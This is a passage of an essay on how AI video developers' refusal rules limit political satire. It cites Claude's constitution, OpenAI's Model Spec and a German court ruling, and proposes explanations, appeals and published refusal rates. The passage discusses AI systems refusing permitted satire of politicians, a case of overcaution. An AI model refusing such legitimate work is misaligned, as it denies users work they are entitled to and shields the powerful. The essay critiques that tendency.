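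How much a developer's rules limit satire depends largely on whether people can use another video generator. Only a few companies make the most capable ones, and they tend to respond to the same lawsuits, regulators and newspaper stories. If all of them refuse to make realistic videos of serving politicians, the politicians gain a protection that no American legislature could constitutionally give them. Open models that people run at home are an alternative for only some satirists.

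The companies also have interests of their own. Claude's constitution includes "reputational, legal, political, or financial harms to Anthropic" among the harms Claude should weigh, and OpenAI's stated goals for its Spec include maintaining the company's "license to operate". These are ordinary business concerns, but a head of government can cause an AI company far more trouble than a satirist can, so a weighing that includes the company's political risk will tend to favour the powerful. But Anthropic also warns Claude against privileging the company's interests and against treating refusal as automatically safe. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to letting people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions".

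These commitments can change quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four revisions of the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and another followed in October. OpenAI publishes these revisions, so outsiders can see what changed, but they usually cannot see how a filter has changed or why it blocked a particular clip.

German law offers a compromise. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook may enforce community standards stricter than the law, because the company has rights of its own. But Facebook must tell users when it removes a post, give reasons, let them reply and then decide again. Requiring reasons for every refused prompt would be excessive, because the user hasn't yet said anything in public and can reword the request. But if a user repeatedly fails to get a political sketch made, an explanation and a human review would be a small burden on the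 company. OpenAI already lets users appeal when they think it has enforced its policies wrongly. Publishing how often models refuse requests for satire of each politician would also show whether they refuse more often for some than for others.
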